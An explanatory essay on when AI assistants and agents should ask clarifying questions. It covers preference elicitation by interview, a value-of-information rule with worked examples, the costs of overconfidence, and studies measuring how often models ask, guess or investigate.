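Active learning can only use the examples in the pool, but a language model can invent its own or ask users what they want. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. It asked them to judge cases it had made up, answer yes-or-no questions or answer open-ended ones. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

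The study had 388 participants, with roughly 20 to 30 for each combination of method and subject. The interviews led to better predictions than people's own paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on every subject, though for the loaf of bread the groups were too small to rule out chance. People found being interviewed no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

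The written paragraphs failed partly because people don't know their own rules very well. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". People who had described their taste in articles rated how well they had covered it 5.3 out of 7, then lowered that to 3.9 after seeing the test cases.

A better prior couldn't have replaced these interviews, because the participants disagreed with each other. On average, their answers to a test question were about as unpredictable as a vote split 77 to 23.

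Li and colleagues also tried choosing articles from a pool by uncertainty, by variety and at random, with GPT-4 simulating the users. They found no significant difference between the three methods, and an earlier study of in-context learning had also found little difference. So the large advantage of uncertainty sampling on Waterbirds may not carry over to examples in a prompt.

### What is a question worth?

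Interviewing someone for five minutes makes sense for a system they will use every day, but not for a request that takes ten seconds. A simple rule is to ask when the expected loss from acting on the likeliest reading is greater than the cost of the question:

$$(1-p)\,L>c$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the most likely interpretation is right, $L$ is the loss if it is wrong, and $c$ is the burden that asking places on the user.

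Suppose a user tells an assistant to pay "the Baker invoice", and there are two. The assistant is 80% sure that the user means the newer one. Paying the wrong one would take the user 30 minutes to sort out, and answering a question would take one minute. The expected loss from guessing is $0.2\times30=6$ minutes, so the assistant should ask. If the assistant were instead 80% sure which folder to save the receipt in, and a mistake took two minutes to fix, the expected loss would be 0.4 minutes and the assistant should just choose.

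The rule assumes that the answer is reliable. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on assistants that remember their users' preferences, includes the chance of a wrong answer in the expected loss from asking. If the user misreads one question in 20, asking about the invoice loses $1+0.05\times30=2.5$ minutes on average. That is still less than the 6 minutes expected from acting without asking, but an assistant that was 93% sure should now act, since its expected loss is 2.1 minutes.

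Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general version, which also covers partial answers and actions that are acceptable under several readings. The value of a question $q$ is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\sum_y p(y\mid q)\,\max_a \mathrm{EU}(a\mid b_y)-\max_a \mathrm{EU}(a\mid b)$$

where $b$ is the model's current belief about what the user wants, $b_y$ is its belief after hearing the answer $y$, and $\mathrm{EU}$ is the expected benefit of an action $a$. The model asks if this value exceeds the cost. With two readings and a reliable answer, the formula reduces to the simple rule. It also gives no value to a question whose answer wouldn't change what the model does, however much uncertainty it would remove. (The idea is much older than language models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.)

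People seem to follow roughly this rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 participants situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. People who were unsure what the customer wanted tended to list everything when the menu was short, but more often asked what kind of drink the customer preferred when the menu was long. A second experiment varied the stakes, comparing opening the wrong cabinet with breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Any doubt about what was meant raised people's likelihood of asking by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, while higher stakes raised it by only about 4.

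*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working on a task together rarely asked about ambiguous references. They usually acted on a guess, even though the confusion could cause trouble later. Language models given the same conversations sometimes asked for clarification.

Acting first can be sensible if the user will see the result and can easily correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a system that compares the value of asking with the value of acting and then hearing a correction. When simulated users could correct its answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions than the other methods tested and needed fewer clarifications in total. In a separate test on cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of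 the preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

### How an overconfident prior prevents a useful question

The rule depends on $p$, and a model with a misleading prior will get $p$ wrong. Suppose the assistant assigns 99% probability to its guess about the Baker invoice, but guesses like this are right only 80% of the time. It calculates an expected loss of $0.01\times30=0.3$ minutes, less than the one minute a question takes, so it pays without asking. Over 100 such requests it makes 20 wrong payments, which lose the user 600 minutes. Asking every time would have taken 100 minutes.

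Underconfidence wastes much less time here. An assistant with 80% stated confidence that is right 99% of the time will ask 100 questions, taking 100 minutes, to avoid one mistake that would lose 30 minutes. It wastes 70 minutes, compared with 500 for the overconfident assistant.

Higher stakes can make up for some overconfidence. If a wrong payment wasted 3,000 minutes, even the assistant that was 99% sure would expect to lose 30 minutes and would ask. But if the second invoice never occurs to the assistant, it will expect to lose nothing, however high the stakes are.

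Dong and colleagues tested the rule with a real model's probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash played a guessing game in which a correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis 10. When each question carried a penalty of 0.05 points, the rule scored 5.0, against 3.7 for the best alternative, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for the task. When the penalty was 0.20, the rule scored −1.0, and never asking would have scored 0. The models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses, which may have contributed to the negative score.

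A fixed confidence threshold, such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure", has a different weakness. The best threshold in this game was 90% when the penalty per question was small and 50% when it was 0.10 points, so a developer would have to find a new threshold for every situation.

### How often do models ask?

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, more than half of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply told to answer, even the models that sought clarification most often did so on only about 5%. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

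These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so they were worse at recognizing ambiguity than they appear. Asking also isn't always the best response to a question like this one. An answer that names all three actresses is more useful than a clarifying question and requires almost no effort from the user.

A wrong guess does more harm when the model spends a long time acting on it. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three research agents, which search the web and write long reports. They compared the initial and final versions of 176 queries that three junior researchers had reworded after a disappointing answer. The initial version often left out the question's scope, such as the place or period (45%), or a technical term (37%). Wen, Dong and colleagues then removed such details from the queries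 in existing benchmarks.

With all these details removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 13–18% of queries, depending on the benchmark, and the other two agents asked on 2% or less. The reports met 26–65% less of what the original queries required, but their citations were as accurate as before, so a reader would have had little sign that anything was missing. The test seems to have had no user to answer the agents' questions, so some of GPT-5.4's loss may come from runs in which it asked. More of the agents' search terms came from neither the query nor the documents they had found, which suggests that they were filling the gaps from their training.

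The agent's default interpretation sometimes matched what the user meant. One query asked how the drug methotrexate treats moderate-to-severe eczema. When the query omitted the severity, the agent still discussed moderate and severe cases, and its report kept a perfect score. The default was wrong for another query, which asked about using an inhaled drug to stop bleeding after tonsil surgery. When that query omitted the surgery, the agent wrote mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

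Scores generally fell further for agents that stated an assumption before continuing than for agents that noticed no ambiguity, perhaps because agents notice ambiguity mainly when it is severe. A stated assumption can still help a user who reads it, but by then the agent has written the report.

More reasoning alone doesn't seem to stop models from guessing when they should ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification once its reasoning effort was above the low setting. They think it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer, not to check whether it was answering the right question.

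### Learning to ask well

Telling a model to ask when it is unsure doesn't work reliably either. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to do this either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead trained a model with two rewards. The first depends on whether the query was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. The second measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, which teaches the model what to ask.

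Training can make models ask more. An agent trained with a related method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions. It correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time across vague and clear instructions. The second figure matters because an agent that asked about everything would score 100% on the first.

Too many questions burden the user and may not improve the result. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied the questions a model asks a simulated user before starting a programming task. Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose. A model trained to ask only relevant questions that users could answer did as well as GPT-5, asking an average of 3.0 questions compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Different models also make different mistakes. On *LHAW*'s long agent tasks, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything,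 while Gemini models failed to ask enough in 31% of theirs.

Most of these tests used a language model in place of the user. That makes them cheaper, but they don't measure how much the questions would annoy a real person, and the simulated user's preferences are usually fully specified from the start. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could stand in for people fairly well in tasks about articles and email addresses, but not in one about the ethics of stealing bread.

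### When the user doesn't know the answer

Asking a question doesn't help if the user lacks the information to answer it. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a user whose online checkout keeps timing out and who asks a coding agent to make it retry the payment. The payment records show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so retrying would charge customers twice. The user doesn't know this because they haven't looked at the records, so they would probably answer "yes" if the agent asked, "Should I retry every failed payment?"

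This situation seems to be common. In 100 real coding sessions, Liu and colleagues found that 56% of the first instructions left out something the project turned out to need. By examining the project, an agent could have worked out 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

The study tested agents on 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements. The first instruction covered at most two, but the agent could discover the rest from the files or by running tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol met all five requirements in 64% of the tasks when given complete instructions, but in 11% on its first attempt with partial instructions. The success rates of the other seven leading models fell by between 53 and 67 percentage points. The agents could ask the simulated user questions, but the user didn't know the missing requirements either.

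An agent can therefore investigate instead of asking or guessing. The same rule applies, except that $c$ is now mostly computing time rather than the user's attention, so it is often worth checking things that would not be worth asking the user about. But the agent also has to use what it finds. In 21 of 100 failed attempts that Liu and colleagues examined, a test the agent had run showed the problem, and the agent still hadn't fixed it after four tries.
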